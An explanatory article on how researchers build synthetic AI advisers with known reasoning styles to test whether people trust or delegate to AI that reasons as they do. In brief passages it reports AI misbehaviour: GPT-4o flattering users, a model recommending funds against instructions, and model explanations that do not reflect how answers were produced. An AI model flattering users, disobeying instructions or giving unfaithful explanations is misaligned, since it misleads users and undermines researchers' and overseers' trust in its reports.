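# Synthetic AI advisers in experiments on human-AI alignment

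## What a synthetic adviser is and why researchers build one

A synthetic adviser is an AI decision-support tool, real or simulated, that researchers build for an experiment so that they know and control how it decides. They use it to study whether people trust an AI more, follow its advice more often or hand more decisions over to it when it reasons the way those people do. Researchers could instead test a deployed AI product or model, but they would not control its behaviour.

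In a simple version of such an experiment, a participant might read about two patients who need the same donor kidney. One is 30 and has waited a year for a transplant, and the other is 60 and has waited six years. The participant gives the kidney to the younger patient because a younger person will gain more years of life from it. An AI adviser then works through several similar cases on the screen. Researchers choose at random whether this adviser ranks patients by the years of life they stand to gain, as the participant did, or by their time on the waiting list. Finally, the participant rates the adviser, or receives a new case and chooses whether to decide it or let the adviser decide. If the two advisers are otherwise alike, and participants with a matching adviser rate it higher or let it decide more cases, the match is the likely cause.

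The two advisers differ in their reasoning style, meaning the rule, priorities or values they use to get from the facts of a case to a recommendation. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* that an adviser can reach the same conclusion as a person for different reasons, or share the person's reasons and reach a different conclusion. Decision alignment means that the adviser recommends the option the participant chooses, or the one the participant's measured values favour. Reason alignment means that the adviser justifies its recommendation by the considerations the participant gives most weight.

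Their example is a parent who puts family first and has to choose between a promotion and more time with the children. An adviser might recommend the family time because being present is how a parent cares for children, which matches both this parent's decision and the reason for it. It might recommend the family time because turning the promotion down keeps the parent free for a bigger one later, which is a reason this parent does not share. Or it might recommend the promotion because the extra money will help care for the children in the long run, which applies the parent's own reason to the opposite decision. In the kidney experiment above, the two kinds of alignment usually occur together, since an adviser with the participant's priorities will usually pick the same patient as the participant. That experiment therefore could not show which kind people care about.

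Decision alignment is defined by a participant's measured values. Park and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire about values and worked out from the scores which option in each dilemma those values favoured. They did not ask participants to solve the dilemmas. A parent who scores high on family may still take the promotion, and Park and colleagues accept this because they used the scores to construct the advisers and did not claim to predict what anyone would do.

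Trust is a participant's stated willingness to depend on the adviser, and reliance is how far their decisions follow its recommendations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on people deciding with AI help, similarly distinguishes a subjective attitude from observable behaviour. A person may have to rely on a system without trusting it much. Delegation goes further than either, because the participant lets the adviser decide or act in their place. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) also counts it as delegation when a person lets an AI's answer stand without revision. Under the definitions used here, that is reliance, and delegation begins when the person gives up the decision itself. The difference matters in practice, since more of Park and colleagues' participants rejected every adviser when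 it would act for them than when they would only consult it.

Researchers build a synthetic adviser to gain experimental control, the ability to change one feature of the adviser while holding the others fixed. Doing so may reduce ecological validity, which is how closely the people, task, adviser and stakes in an experiment resemble those in real use. For example, a volunteer allocating a hypothetical kidney lacks a transplant surgeon's training and faces lower stakes. Testing a product that people already use seems an obvious alternative, since it would bring the experiment somewhat closer to real use.

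### Why not test a product that people already use?

To test whether people trust an adviser more when its reasoning style matches theirs, a researcher has to know how the adviser reasons. Nobody knows this about a deployed language model. The model can explain its answer fluently on request, but as Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*, a paper calling for AI that reasons as its users do, there is often no guarantee that the stated reasons produced the answer. Researchers who examined the step-by-step rationales of language models found that they frequently diverge from the underlying computation. Training a model on written principles does not solve the problem, because the principles shape its behaviour only indirectly, and a reply that cites one does not prove that the principle influenced the advice.

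In a single case, participants respond only to the printed reasons, however the machine reached its decision, so an adviser made entirely of prewritten text can serve as a test object. Over a series of cases, it also matters whether the adviser's decisions follow from its stated reasons. A chatbot that justifies one kidney decision by years of life gained may settle the next one in a way that this rule forbids. The participant has then watched an inconsistent adviser, while the researcher has recorded it as one that puts years of life first. Delegation makes this problem worse, because the participant agrees to future decisions on the basis of reasons already given.

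Deployed systems also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of alignment. If people place more trust in a chatbot that agrees with them than in one that doesn't, the reason may be that it is also more accurate, writes better or has a familiar name. Some people may also have chosen it long ago because they liked its answers. Accuracy is probably the worst of these confounds. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that people may prefer a tool simply because they believe it is dramatically more accurate, so they asked participants to imagine AIs of equal accuracy. Researchers can't make two commercial chatbots equally accurate. Brand is easier to control. Park and colleagues named their advisers AdvisorBot Blue, Green and Pink, and varied which colour went with which kind of alignment across participants, so that neither a familiar company nor a favourite colour could bias the result.

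The cleanest test would show people the same system giving the same advice for different reasons. An off-the-shelf chatbot has no setting that changes only the reasons. When asked to argue from a different value, it writes a new reply, which may be longer, warmer or less confident, or may make the opposite recommendation. A researcher can instead dictate both the recommendation and the value, then generate, check and save the texts, which is roughly what Park and colleagues did. But the researcher is then using a language model to write a synthetic adviser rather than testing the deployed system.

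Companies also replace their models, so a study of last year's product may be impossible to repeat. Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* reported that subscribers would lose GPT-5.5, a model from the American company OpenAI, in all three products on October 14, 2026. According to OpenAI's notice of that date, as reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the model was retired from these products, but access through the API, which programmers use to call a model from their own software, did not change. A researcher who ran an experiment with GPT-5.5 inside ChatGPT in the summer therefore could not repeat it there in November, while one who had used the API still could.

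That second researcher has only a limited time to use the model. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model from the API, barring safety or compliance concerns, and it scheduled GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and o1 to shut down there on October 23, 2026. Six months is a short time to run an experiment, publish it and have someone else repeat it.

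An adviser can also change while its model name stays the same. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe such a change to GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model that works through a problem before it answers. On January 10, 2026, the company reduced the model's thinking time on two settings and, by mistake, on a third, which it corrected on February 4. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and withdrew the update within days because the model's replies had become overly agreeable. A change like that partway through data collection would be especially damaging to a study of whether people like advisers that agree with them.

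Two participants may not even have the same adviser on the same day. According to Releasebot's copy of the notice, on October 29, 2026, OpenAI made GPT-6's replies shorter and less flattering for people on its free and cheapest plans but did not change the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a switch during use, in which a user on the $200 plan who reaches the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro moves automatically to GPT-5.6 Thinking.

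Instability is the easiest of these defects to fix. Some developers publish models that other people can store and run on their own machines, as OpenAI did with two in August 2025, and a stored copy does not change. But researchers still cannot verify the model's reasons or separate its accuracy and prose style from its values. A synthetic adviser made of saved text avoids the problem of changing versions entirely. Park and colleagues used GPT-5.5 in preparing their dilemmas, and it was removed from ChatGPT a few weeks before their paper came out. This did not harm the experiment, because they print every reply in an appendix and anyone can show those replies to new participants.

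### Where the method comes from

Researchers simulated intelligent machines long before they had chatbots to study. In the early 1980s J. F. Kelley, then at Johns Hopkins University, wanted to design a calendar program that would take requests in ordinary English, which computers then handled badly. He had people type requests to what they believed was the finished program, while a hidden experimenter interpreted them. Researchers call this a Wizard of Oz study, after the man behind the curtain in that story. Participants respond to what they believe is a machine, whether or not one exists, and much of the later work with simulated AI relies on this. The human operator is a weakness for research on reasoning styles, because a person who improvises answers will not reason in exactly the same way for the first participant and the hundredth.

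The division of roles came from psychologists who study how people take advice from other people. In a 1995 experiment, Sniezek and Buckley used what they called a judge-advisor system, in which advisers make recommendations and one person, the judge, makes the final decision. Researchers who study human-AI decisions have since given the adviser's role to a machine. The judge usually decides once before seeing the advice and once after, so that researchers can see whether the judge changed their mind. Raees and Papangelis found this kind of sequence in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed.

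The practice of setting an adviser's quality in advance comes from research on automation. In experiments on alarms and detection aids, researchers decide beforehand how often the aid will be right, say on 80 trials out of 100, and sometimes which trials it will fail on. They then observe how much operators rely on it. An alarm has no values that its operator could share or reject. Alignment experiments therefore also preset how the adviser makes decisions, in addition to its reliability when the task has right answers.

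### From a verbal description to a fitted model

A synthetic adviser can be anything from a few sentences on a page to a working model of the participant. Experiments on human-AI decisions do not always use one. Raees and Papangelis classed the AI as simulated in seven of the 22 studies they classified and as actual in the other 15. Those studies mainly tested whether people can tell good advice from bad, which is easier to study with a real system than a question about shared reasons is.

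The least realistic stand-in is a verbal description. Keswani and colleagues gave 150 people short accounts of three imaginary AIs and asked which they would prefer in each of 16 fields, including weather prediction and bail decisions. None of the AIs gave any advice. The first explained itself accurately and worked as a thoughtful, informed person would. The second also explained itself accurately, but its process could feel foreign and was very different from the participant's own. The third could not accurately report how it had arrived at its output. A description lets researchers stipulate properties that nobody can currently build or verify, in this case faithful explanations and exactly equal accuracy. But participants have only the wording to go on, and here it favors the first AI, because "thoughtful" and "informed" are compliments and "foreign" is not. Participants also do not necessarily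 reason as a thoughtful, informed person would, so even a clear preference for the human-like AI, which majorities showed in five of the fields, is not quite a preference for an AI that reasons as they do.

The next type of adviser gives fixed replies, which the researchers write or generate beforehand. Participants read actual advice on an actual case, and everyone in the same condition reads the same words. Park and colleagues prepared four replies to each dilemma and showed each participant three, selected according to their values profile. Fixed replies let researchers inspect every sentence before anyone sees it, but participants cannot ask what a reply meant or get advice on a case for which no reply was prepared. When Park and colleagues moved on to new tasks, participants had to choose among the advisers without seeing how any of them would handle the task.

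A rule-driven program removes part of that limit. The researcher writes down a rule, for instance that the kidney goes to the patient with more years of life to gain and, in a tie, to the one who has waited longer. The program then applies it to any pair of patients whose details come in the expected form. Its explanations can be true by construction because it can print the rule it has just applied, which addresses the worry about hidden reasoning more completely than any other stand-in does. Rules also suit the way many people decide. Keswani and colleagues report that interviews with human decision-makers found many of them using rules with thresholds. However, the program cannot take account of a fact outside its fields, such as a patient having just lost a child, and it cannot hold a conversation.

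A researcher can give a live language model a set style by instructing it to prioritize a certain value, then let participants talk to it. This adviser is close to the tools people actually use, but it also has many of the problems that make those tools unsuitable for experiments. The model may not do what the researcher asked, and two participants who ask the same question may get different answers. If a company owns the model, the company also decides when to retire it. Saved transcripts at least let the researcher check afterwards whether each reply kept to its assigned style.

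A model fitted to each participant is at the far end of the range. Researchers usually make one by showing the person pairs of cases, recording which they choose, and having a program find the weights that best reproduce those choices. This is the most realistic stand-in only in that it copies an individual, as a personal AI delegate would have to. It may be no better at conversation than a rule-driven program. A more serious doubt, raised by Keswani and colleagues, is that several such models assume people add up weighted considerations and pick the option with the highest total, but their makers did not test whether people decide that way.

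A made-up example shows how the assumption can mislead. Say a participant gives the kidney to anyone who has waited more than five years, and otherwise to the younger patient. A program has fitted this score to the participant's choices:

score = years waited − 0.1 × age

The model scores a 60-year-old who has waited nine years at 9 − 6 = 3 and a 50-year-old who has waited one year at 1 − 5 = −4, so it chooses the 60-year-old, as does the participant. Both also choose a 25-year-old who has waited two years (−0.5) over a 60-year-old who has waited three (−3). They disagree when a 60-year-old has waited five and a half years (−0.5) and a 25-year-old has waited four and a half (2). The model picks the 25-year-old, but the participant, whose rule has a cutoff at five years, picks the 60-year-old. On a test made up of cases like the first two, this model would have perfect decision alignment,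 and its record would not show that it had never learned the participant's rule.

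## How an adviser is given a known reasoning style

A researcher can write the adviser's decision rule, set the weights of its goals and let a program work out the advice, or tell a language model how to behave. Each method gives the researcher less control over what participants see than the one before it, but more flexibility.

### Explicit decision rules

When an adviser follows an explicit rule, participants see its decisions, often with a line of explanation, and sometimes the rule itself. The main danger is that they see only cases in which the rule doesn't affect the decision.

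Suppose two advisers each choose which of two kidney patients should get a transplant, based on the years of life each patient would gain and the years each has already waited. Adviser W adds the two numbers for each patient and picks the one with the higher total. Adviser T picks the patient who has waited at least three years longer or, if neither has, the one who would gain more years. A large gain can therefore make up for a shorter wait under W, but under T it can do so only when the difference in waiting is less than three years.

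| Patient A (gain, wait) | Patient B (gain, wait) | Adviser W picks | Adviser T picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 6 | 8, 2 | A (18 to 10) | A (waited 4 years longer) |
| 10, 5 | 9, 4 | A (15 to 13) | A (similar waits, larger gain) |
| 15, 2 | 6, 6 | A (17 to 12) | B (waited 4 years longer) |
| 10, 3 | 9, 5 | B (14 to 13) | A (similar waits, larger gain) |

In the top two rows, both numbers favour Patient A, so almost any sensible rule picks A. A participant who saw only such cases could not tell the advisers apart. The advisers' reasoning styles become visible when the two numbers favour different patients and the advisers disagree, as they do over (15, 2) and (6, 6).

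That pair alone doesn't show participants that T has a cutoff. In every case like it, T picks the patient with the longer wait and W picks the one with the larger gain, so a participant could reasonably conclude that T considers only waiting time. Participants also need cases like the bottom row, where the waits differ by only two years, so T picks the patient with the larger gain and W picks the one who has waited longer.

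Random sampling rarely produces such cases. If a program drew whole-number gains from 1 to 20 years and waits from 0 to 10, W and T would disagree on about 16% of pairs, and fewer than 1% of pairs would resemble the bottom row. About 18% of participants shown ten random cases would see no disagreement. The researcher therefore has to choose the cases, so participants see the advisers disagree much more often than they would in use.

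A rule can also behave in ways its author did not foresee. For example, suppose three patients have gains and years waited of (13, 0), (10, 2) and (7, 4). T picks the first over the second and the second over the third, because the waits in each pair differ by only two years, so the gain decides. But it picks the third over the first, who has waited four years less. Someone who saw all three pairs might think the adviser was broken. Running the rule on every planned pair beforehand would catch this.

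### Where the rules should come from

A researcher can invent W and T, but perhaps nobody decides that way. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney, to find the rules people do use. The participants imagined serving on a hospital committee designing an allocation policy. They said which facts about a patient should count, then chose between patients in three pairs and explained each choice. Six features described each patient, including years of life gained, years waited and number of dependents. The researchers tailored one pair to the participant's stated concerns and took the other two from an earlier study in which many people had changed their answers when they saw the same pair again.

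Ten of the 20 participants applied a threshold or otherwise reshaped a number before using it. Some considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. Some counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years. One participant called a two-year difference in waiting time small and decided by a five-year difference in life expectancy instead, as T would have done for that pair. Four participants gave the patients points for favourable features and compared the totals, which is closer to W. Eight decided a hard case on a single prominent feature.

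W is a linear model of the kind researchers often fit to people's choices, so every extra year adds the same amount to a patient's score. Keswani and colleagues point out that a linear model cannot represent someone for whom only the first dependent matters. It also cannot represent someone for whom dependents matter only if the patient is young, because it weights each feature independently of the others.

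Twenty interviews can show that threshold rules exist but not how common they are. The interviewers had told participants that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average, and several of those who began counting at around five years were using that figure, so a different briefing might have moved the cutoff. The reasons participants gave may also not be the ones behind their choices, which is the same doubt that makes a chatbot's explanations hard to use. When the interviewers described five strategies, many participants said that weighing and adding fitted them best, though they could not give exact weights. Four changed their minds during the conversation about whether a feature mattered, so an adviser with a fixed rule is more consistent than at least some of the people it imitates.

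Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built rules of this sort into a model that a program can fit to a person's choices. The model first edits each number and then adds the results:

score = h₁(years gained) + h₂(years waited) + …

Each h is an editing rule that the program learns from the choices. It can ignore a number, level off as the number grows, or jump at a threshold, for example by giving nothing for waits of up to six years and one point for longer waits. In a linear model, every h must be a straight line. The program turns the difference between two patients' scores into a probability of choosing the first. A more flexible version lets the rule for one number depend on another number. When fitted to one real participant's choices, it counted years gained only if the patient had no dependents.

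Cousins and colleagues wrote five deciders with known rules to test whether the method could recover them. One gives a point to the patient with more years to gain, a point to any patient with dependents and a point to any patient who has waited more than six years. It adds random noise to the difference in points before choosing. The model, fitted on part of the 1,000 comparisons per decider and tested on the rest, recovered the jumps in points at the first dependent and at six years of waiting.

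The new model's predictions improved much less than its description of the rule. For that decider, it was right on 76% of new choices, against 74% for a logistic model, which adds up weighted numbers as W does and converts the result into a probability. Across all five deciders, the new model scored 89% and the logistic model 85%. On two sets of real choices, from 15 and 40 people, the new model scored 90% both times and the logistic model 90% and 89%. Someone choosing an adviser by predictive accuracy alone could have picked either, because most cases in the real data, as with W and T, do not separate a threshold from a straight line.

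Unlike a handwritten rule, the fitted model cannot reproduce T exactly, whatever editing rules are chosen. It gives each patient a single score, and scores cannot go round in a circle as T does with the three patients above. This matters because seven of the 20 people interviewed seemed to set aside small differences between patients, as T does. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that real decisions sometimes break the consistency they assume, and that their model may therefore describe an idealized version of a person.

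### Weighted goals in a planning program

Rules become unwieldy when outcomes are uncertain and one decision affects the next. The researcher can instead state how much each goal matters and leave a planning program to work out which recommendation serves the goals best. Bhat, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, did this with a video game in which a soldier searches a town for gunmen. At each building the participant either sends in an armoured robot first, which takes about 15 seconds, or enters unprotected and loses health if a gunman is inside. A software adviser recommends one or the other. It tries to keep this cost low:

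cost = health weight × health lost + time weight × time lost

The two weights add up to 1, so a single number fixes the style. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated the same task with a loss of 10 for meeting a gunman unprotected and a loss of 10 for the time the armoured robot takes. Suppose the chance of a gunman is 90%. With a health weight of 0.5, the expected loss is 0.5 × 10 × 0.9 = 4.5 for entering unprotected and 0.5 × 10 = 5 for sending the robot, so the adviser recommends going straight in. With a health weight of 0.7, the expected losses are 6.3 and 3, so it recommends the robot. When both losses are 10, equal weights never favour protection, however likely a gunman is. A researcher who assumed that equal weights give a moderate style, without working through the recommendations, could easily miss this.

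When the chance of a gunman is 10%, both advisers recommend going in. This matches the simulation, where a person with a health weight of 0.7 lost trust in the adviser with a weight of 0.5 as gunmen became more common, but kept it when they were rare. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues conclude that aligned values matter for trust when the risk is high. For this pairing, a simpler possible explanation is that the two sets of weights mostly produce the same advice when the risk is low. Some benefit from alignment was also built into the simulation, because its formula raises a simulated person's trust when a recommendation turns out better, by that person's own weights, than the alternative.

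Trust was generally low even when a very cautious simulated person had an equally cautious adviser. The adviser considered what might happen, but the person judged it by the outcome, so a precaution looked like wasted time when the building turned out to be empty.

Bhat, Shi and colleagues then ran the game with 54 students at the University of Michigan. Each student played three missions of 40 buildings, with a different adviser each time:

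- The non-learner recommended by its own weights and assumed that the student shared them.
- The non-adaptive learner estimated the student's weights from their choices and used the estimate to predict their behaviour, but went on recommending by its own weights.
- The adaptive learner adopted the estimated weights and recommended by them.

Students saw a drone's estimate of the danger, the usual search times and the recommendation. They did not see the weights, and nobody told them which adviser they had. After each building they rated their trust on a slider.

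In one experiment with 24 students, the program started with no information about what students care about. Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.65 for the adaptive learner, 0.45 for the non-adaptive learner and 0.42 for the non-learner. Students followed the adaptive learner's recommendation at 35.6 of the 40 buildings, compared with 28.7 for the non-adaptive learner and 28.2 for the non-learner. Estimating a student's weights had almost no effect on trust or on how often students followed recommendations unless the program also used the estimate to change its advice.

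It is harder to say what students were responding to, because they could judge an adviser only by its recommendations and may have mistaken different priorities for incompetence. Their combined score for health and time did not differ significantly between advisers, probably because the drone's estimate was usually enough for them to decide on their own.

The other experiment, with 30 students, began from weights typical of earlier players from the same university, who had leaned towards saving health. This time trust was almost identical, at 0.72 for the adaptive learner, 0.71 for the non-adaptive learner and 0.73 for the non-learner. Students said they would be less willing to rely on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner (3.70 against 4.34 on a seven-point scale). Bhat, Shi and colleagues suggest that the adaptive learner's small adjustments made it less predictable. An adaptive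 adviser's style is also harder to treat as known, because its weights change during the mission and differ between students. The researcher knows how the weights change but has to record them at every step to know their values.

### Language models with instructions

Unlike a planning program, a language model can respond in words to a participant's reasons, but the researcher sets only the instructions and background information, and the model writes the text that the participant reads. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to make two advisers for a simulated investing platform. RecommendAI proposed two to four funds when the participant pressed a button. ExtendAI asked participants to write down what they planned to buy or sell and why, then returned their text with its comments inserted in bold. The researchers instructed it to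 point out gaps and leave the choice of funds to the participant.

The 21 participants, most of them experienced investors, built a portfolio from 31 funds for an imaginary cautious 40-year-old. They made their opening trades alone and then revised the portfolio twice, once with each adviser, in random order. Each adviser answered only once. The later rounds were set in 2026 and 2028, with invented news and prices, so that nobody could rely on memories of the market.

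A round took 17.5 minutes on average with ExtendAI, about half of it spent writing the rationale, and 8.6 minutes with RecommendAI. Before seeing how their investments had done, 86% of the 21 participants were confident in their decisions with RecommendAI and 67% in their decisions with ExtendAI. Afterwards, 43% were satisfied with their RecommendAI decisions and 67% with their ExtendAI ones. Trust was 76% for ExtendAI and 71% for RecommendAI, a difference of one person. Eleven participants preferred RecommendAI and ten preferred ExtendAI. Reicherts and colleagues ran no significance tests because they meant the study to be exploratory. The difference between the 86% who were confident in their RecommendAI decisions and the 43% who were later satisfied with them rests on a handful of people and on prices that the researchers made up.

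The instructions in this study specified how the advisers should help more than what they should prioritise. Both advisers were supposed to favour a diversified portfolio and balance risk against return. Some participants wanted to trade on the news instead, and they tended to dismiss both advisers, including the one that had started from their own words. An adviser can comment on a person's reasons without sharing them, so an experiment on reason alignment would have to set the adviser's priorities as well as how it helps.

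The model also did not always follow instructions. In the pilot it sometimes recommended particular funds when told not to, which blurred the difference the researchers wanted to study. In the main study some participants found ExtendAI too positive, which Reicherts and colleagues attribute to GPT-4o itself. That would be a serious fault in a test of alignment, because participants might respond well to the flattery and the researcher would attribute their response to the match in reasoning style. Prewritten replies checked by human readers, like those Park and colleagues used, avoid most of this risk, but an adviser like ExtendAI can't rely on them because it has to answer text the participant has just written.

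### Pure styles or realistic mixtures

Reicherts and colleagues deliberately made their advisers differ sharply, and they acknowledge that this helped produce the conflicts they found, such as the one between advice that is easy to act on and advice that leaves people to think. A real product could offer both by commenting on a user's plan and also suggesting a fund. Researchers who study reasoning styles must likewise choose between advisers that each strictly follow one principle and advisers that mix principles, as people seem to.

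Pure styles make an effect easier to detect statistically. A mixed adviser, M, might add the two kidney numbers as W does, then give four extra points to a patient who has waited at least three years longer. Choosing between (15, 2) and (6, 6), M sides with W, by 17 to 16. Choosing between (13, 2) and (8, 6), it sides with T, by 18 to 15. M seems a more believable colleague than either W or T, but it disagrees with W on only about 6% of the random pairs described earlier, while T disagrees with W on 16%. An experiment that compared W with M would therefore need more cases, more carefully selected cases or more participants to show the same effect.

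Pure styles also have a drawback, because they can produce advice that hardly anyone would give. T would give the kidney to a patient who has waited six years and would gain one year from it, rather than to a patient who has waited three years and would gain 20. If participants then turn against T, they may be rejecting a foolish adviser, which would be little evidence of whether they want one that reasons as they do.

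The two experiments by Bhat, Shi and colleagues suggest how much the choice can matter. Adapting to each student raised trust a great deal when the other advisers started with no idea of what students value, but it had no benefit when those advisers started from the average student's weights. The second comparison better reflects how much people differ, at least among students at one university playing one game in which most want to protect the soldier. Bhat, Shi and colleagues expect personal adaptation to matter more in a more varied population.

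A large effect with pure styles therefore shows that people notice a large mismatch, but not whether they would notice one of ordinary size. A null result is informative if participants can tell W from T and still do not care which one advises them, because a milder contrast is then unlikely to matter to them. Researchers could also vary the distance by giving someone who decides like W an adviser that follows W, M or T, to see at what distance trust begins to fall. To find out which distances are realistic, they have to measure how much real people differ, or take the styles directly from individuals, as researchers in medical triage did when they fitted models to individual medics.

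## Profiling the participant and scoring the match

An adviser that tries to save as many lives as possible is aligned with some people and misaligned with others. Researchers therefore have to measure how each participant makes decisions before they can tell which adviser matches that person, and they have to score how close the match is. A mistake in either step can hide a real effect of alignment, because some participants recorded as having a matching adviser will not have one.

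### How to measure the way someone decides

The quickest method is a questionnaire. In psychologist Shalom Schwartz's Portrait Value Questionnaire, participants rate from 1 to 6 how well each statement in a series describes them. The ratings give scores for ten broad values, such as security, benevolence and achievement. Park and colleagues also used scores like these, which capture what people think matters in general. But someone can rate security and benevolence equally highly, because nothing forces them to choose between the two.

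Other questionnaires measure how people make decisions, regardless of their values. In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) used one that measures vigilance, a tendency to search thoroughly for information before deciding, and buckpassing, a tendency to leave decisions to others. Someone who scores high on buckpassing would agree with "I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me."

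Test cases force participants to make choices that a values questionnaire leaves out. For example, a medic may have time to treat either one critically wounded soldier or three moderately wounded ones. A single answer is ambiguous, since the participant may have picked the three because they were closer. If the details vary across many cases, incidental reasons like this should cancel out and reveal the participant's preference. But test cases can only reveal conflicts that the researcher thought to include. They also don't show how the participant resolved a conflict, and Keswani and colleagues found in their kidney interviews that people use quite different processes.

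Software can also record which information participants open and how long they spend on it. Mei and colleagues asked 810 volunteers to judge whether statements about food were facts or myths, and let them view ChatGPT's verdict and explanation. People with a stronger buckpassing tendency were more likely to open the verdict, spent less time on the explanation and reported relying more on the AI. More vigilant people spent longer on the explanation.

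The same kind of record could show which facts about a patient someone uses, though it is better at ruling out priorities than at establishing them. A participant who never opens a patient's age cannot have based a decision on it, but one who opens it may still ignore it, and a long look can mean careful reading or confusion.

The buckpassing result also matters for comparing advisers, because someone who likes to leave decisions to others may follow a matching adviser and a mismatched one equally often. If each participant sees both, the researcher can compare that person's responses to the two, and a general readiness to follow advice matters less.

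### When stated priorities and choices conflict

Suppose a participant rates saving the most lives as their top priority, then treats the most badly wounded soldier in six cases out of ten. An adviser built from the questionnaire would usually treat the larger group, while one built from the choices would more often treat the most badly wounded soldier. The participant may hold a principle that is hard to apply under pressure, or may never have thought about the principle before rating it in the questionnaire. The cases may also have raised another concern, such as a belief that a medic should never leave a dying patient.

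The researcher has to decide which record to use before looking at the trust ratings. Otherwise they could choose, perhaps without noticing, the one that makes alignment look more effective. Choices are the better guide for predicting what the participant would do in the next case, but people may not want an AI to copy what they do under pressure. In the survey about imaginary AIs by Keswani and colleagues, over a quarter of respondents rated it essential that an AI decide as they would "with sufficient time and information", and another quarter rated this very desirable. A profile made from hurried test cases may not show how the participant would decide under those conditions.

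Researchers could show participants the conflict and ask which answer they stand by, but this may change the answer. *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reports some evidence that people's judgments about who should receive a kidney shifted when they received random feedback on their decision-making that they believed came from an AI. A researcher who tells participants that they put lives first and then shows them an adviser that does the same may have created part of the match. It is safer to keep the profile hidden until the experiment is over.

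### From a few answers to a profile

*Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes a full profiling and scoring procedure for medical triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first. The work is part of In the Moment, a program of the American defence research agency DARPA that studies whether people are more willing to delegate hard decisions to an AI that decides as they do.

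The experiments profile people by decision-maker attributes, which are lasting tendencies in how a person decides hard cases. One attribute is the weight a person gives to the number of lives saved. A medic who scores high on it may treat several moderately injured patients instead of one severely wounded patient, while a medic who scores low would do the reverse. Another is the weight given to survivors' quality of life. A medic who scores high on this favours patients who are expected to recover well enough to return to duty or daily life.

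Participants first take psychometric tests of traits such as risk aversion and deference to rules. They then work through a story about a combat medic, with test cases inserted. In a typical case, they see two casualties and choose one of five courses of action. Each answer is scored on the attribute the case was designed to test.

Cohn and colleagues estimated from preliminary analyses that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 test cases per person in each scenario. They used fewer and turned the answers into a smooth curve with kernel density estimation, which places a small hump over each score and adds the humps together. If four answers score around 0.8 and one scores 0.2, the curve has a tall peak near 0.8 and a low one near 0.2.

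The curve keeps information that an average would lose. Someone who scores 0.5 on every case and someone who alternates between 0 and 1 have the same average, but they decide very differently. When Cohn and colleagues used single-number profiles to compare advisers in a small internal test, alignment scores mostly fell between 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1, even for advisers they had designed to match perfectly. With curves, the scores spread over a wider range.

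Smoothing cannot supply the missing answers, though. Suppose one participant would pick the option that saves more lives in 80% of all possible cases, and another in 50%. After six cases each, there is about a 20% chance that the 50% participant has picked it at least as often as the 80% participant, in which case the researcher would rank them equally or in the wrong order. The chance is 8% after 12 cases and well under 1% after 40. The problem is easy to overlook because a smooth curve drawn through six answers looks as finished as one drawn through 40.

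### Scoring the match

To compare a participant's curve with an adviser's, Cohn and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It is 0 when two distributions are identical and, measured in bits, 1 when they have nothing in common. The standard formula is:

divergence = H(M) − ½ [H(P) + H(Q)]

P is the participant's distribution, Q is the adviser's, and M is the average of the two. H is entropy, which measures how unpredictable the choices are. When there are only two options and someone picks one of them with probability p, it is:

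H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This gives 1 bit for a person who picks each option half the time and 0 for one who always picks the same option. The divergence is based on the idea that mixing two deciders' choices adds hardly any unpredictability if the deciders are similar and a lot if they are different.

Take a participant who picks the lives-saved option 80% of the time, and two possible advisers:

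| Adviser picks lives saved | Average with participant | H of the average | Mean of the two H values | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75% | 0.8113 | 0.8016 | about 0.01 |
| 30% | 55% | 0.9928 | 0.8016 | about 0.19 |

The mean is the same in both rows because someone who picks an option 70% of the time is exactly as predictable as someone who picks it 30% of the time. Subtracting the divergence from 1 gives an alignment score that rises with the match, here 0.99 for one adviser and 0.81 for the other. A researcher who saw only the 0.81 might think the match was good, although this adviser's choice is usually the opposite of the participant's.

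The scale is also uneven. The 30% adviser is five times as far from the participant as the 70% adviser in percentage points, but its divergence is about 20 times as large. The same gap produces a larger divergence near the ends of the range. An adviser that always saves the most lives diverges by 0.05 from a participant who does so 90% of the time, which is five times the divergence between 80% and 70%, also 10 points apart.

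Noise in the profile reduces the contrast between advisers. A participant whose true rate of choosing the lives-saved option is 80% will choose it in exactly four of six cases about a quarter of the time. The researcher then records 67%, and the calculated divergence from the 30% adviser is 0.10 instead of 0.19. If alignment does affect trust, such errors will usually make the effect look weaker than it is.

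A participant and an adviser can also have identical profiles and still disagree on individual cases. Suppose that, across ten cases, the participant picks the lives-saved option in all but the first two and the adviser picks it in all but the last two. Both pick it 80% of the time, so the divergence is 0, but they disagree on four cases. The score compares their overall tendencies, so it doesn't reflect the disagreements that a participant watching the adviser sees.

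*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) avoided profile noise by using no profile and checking whether the AI made the same choice as the participant in the case at hand. The 263 participants, civilians without medical training, worked through simulated triage. When the AI's choice matched theirs, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great. But agreement on one case is weak evidence of agreement on the next, which someone needs to predict before delegating.

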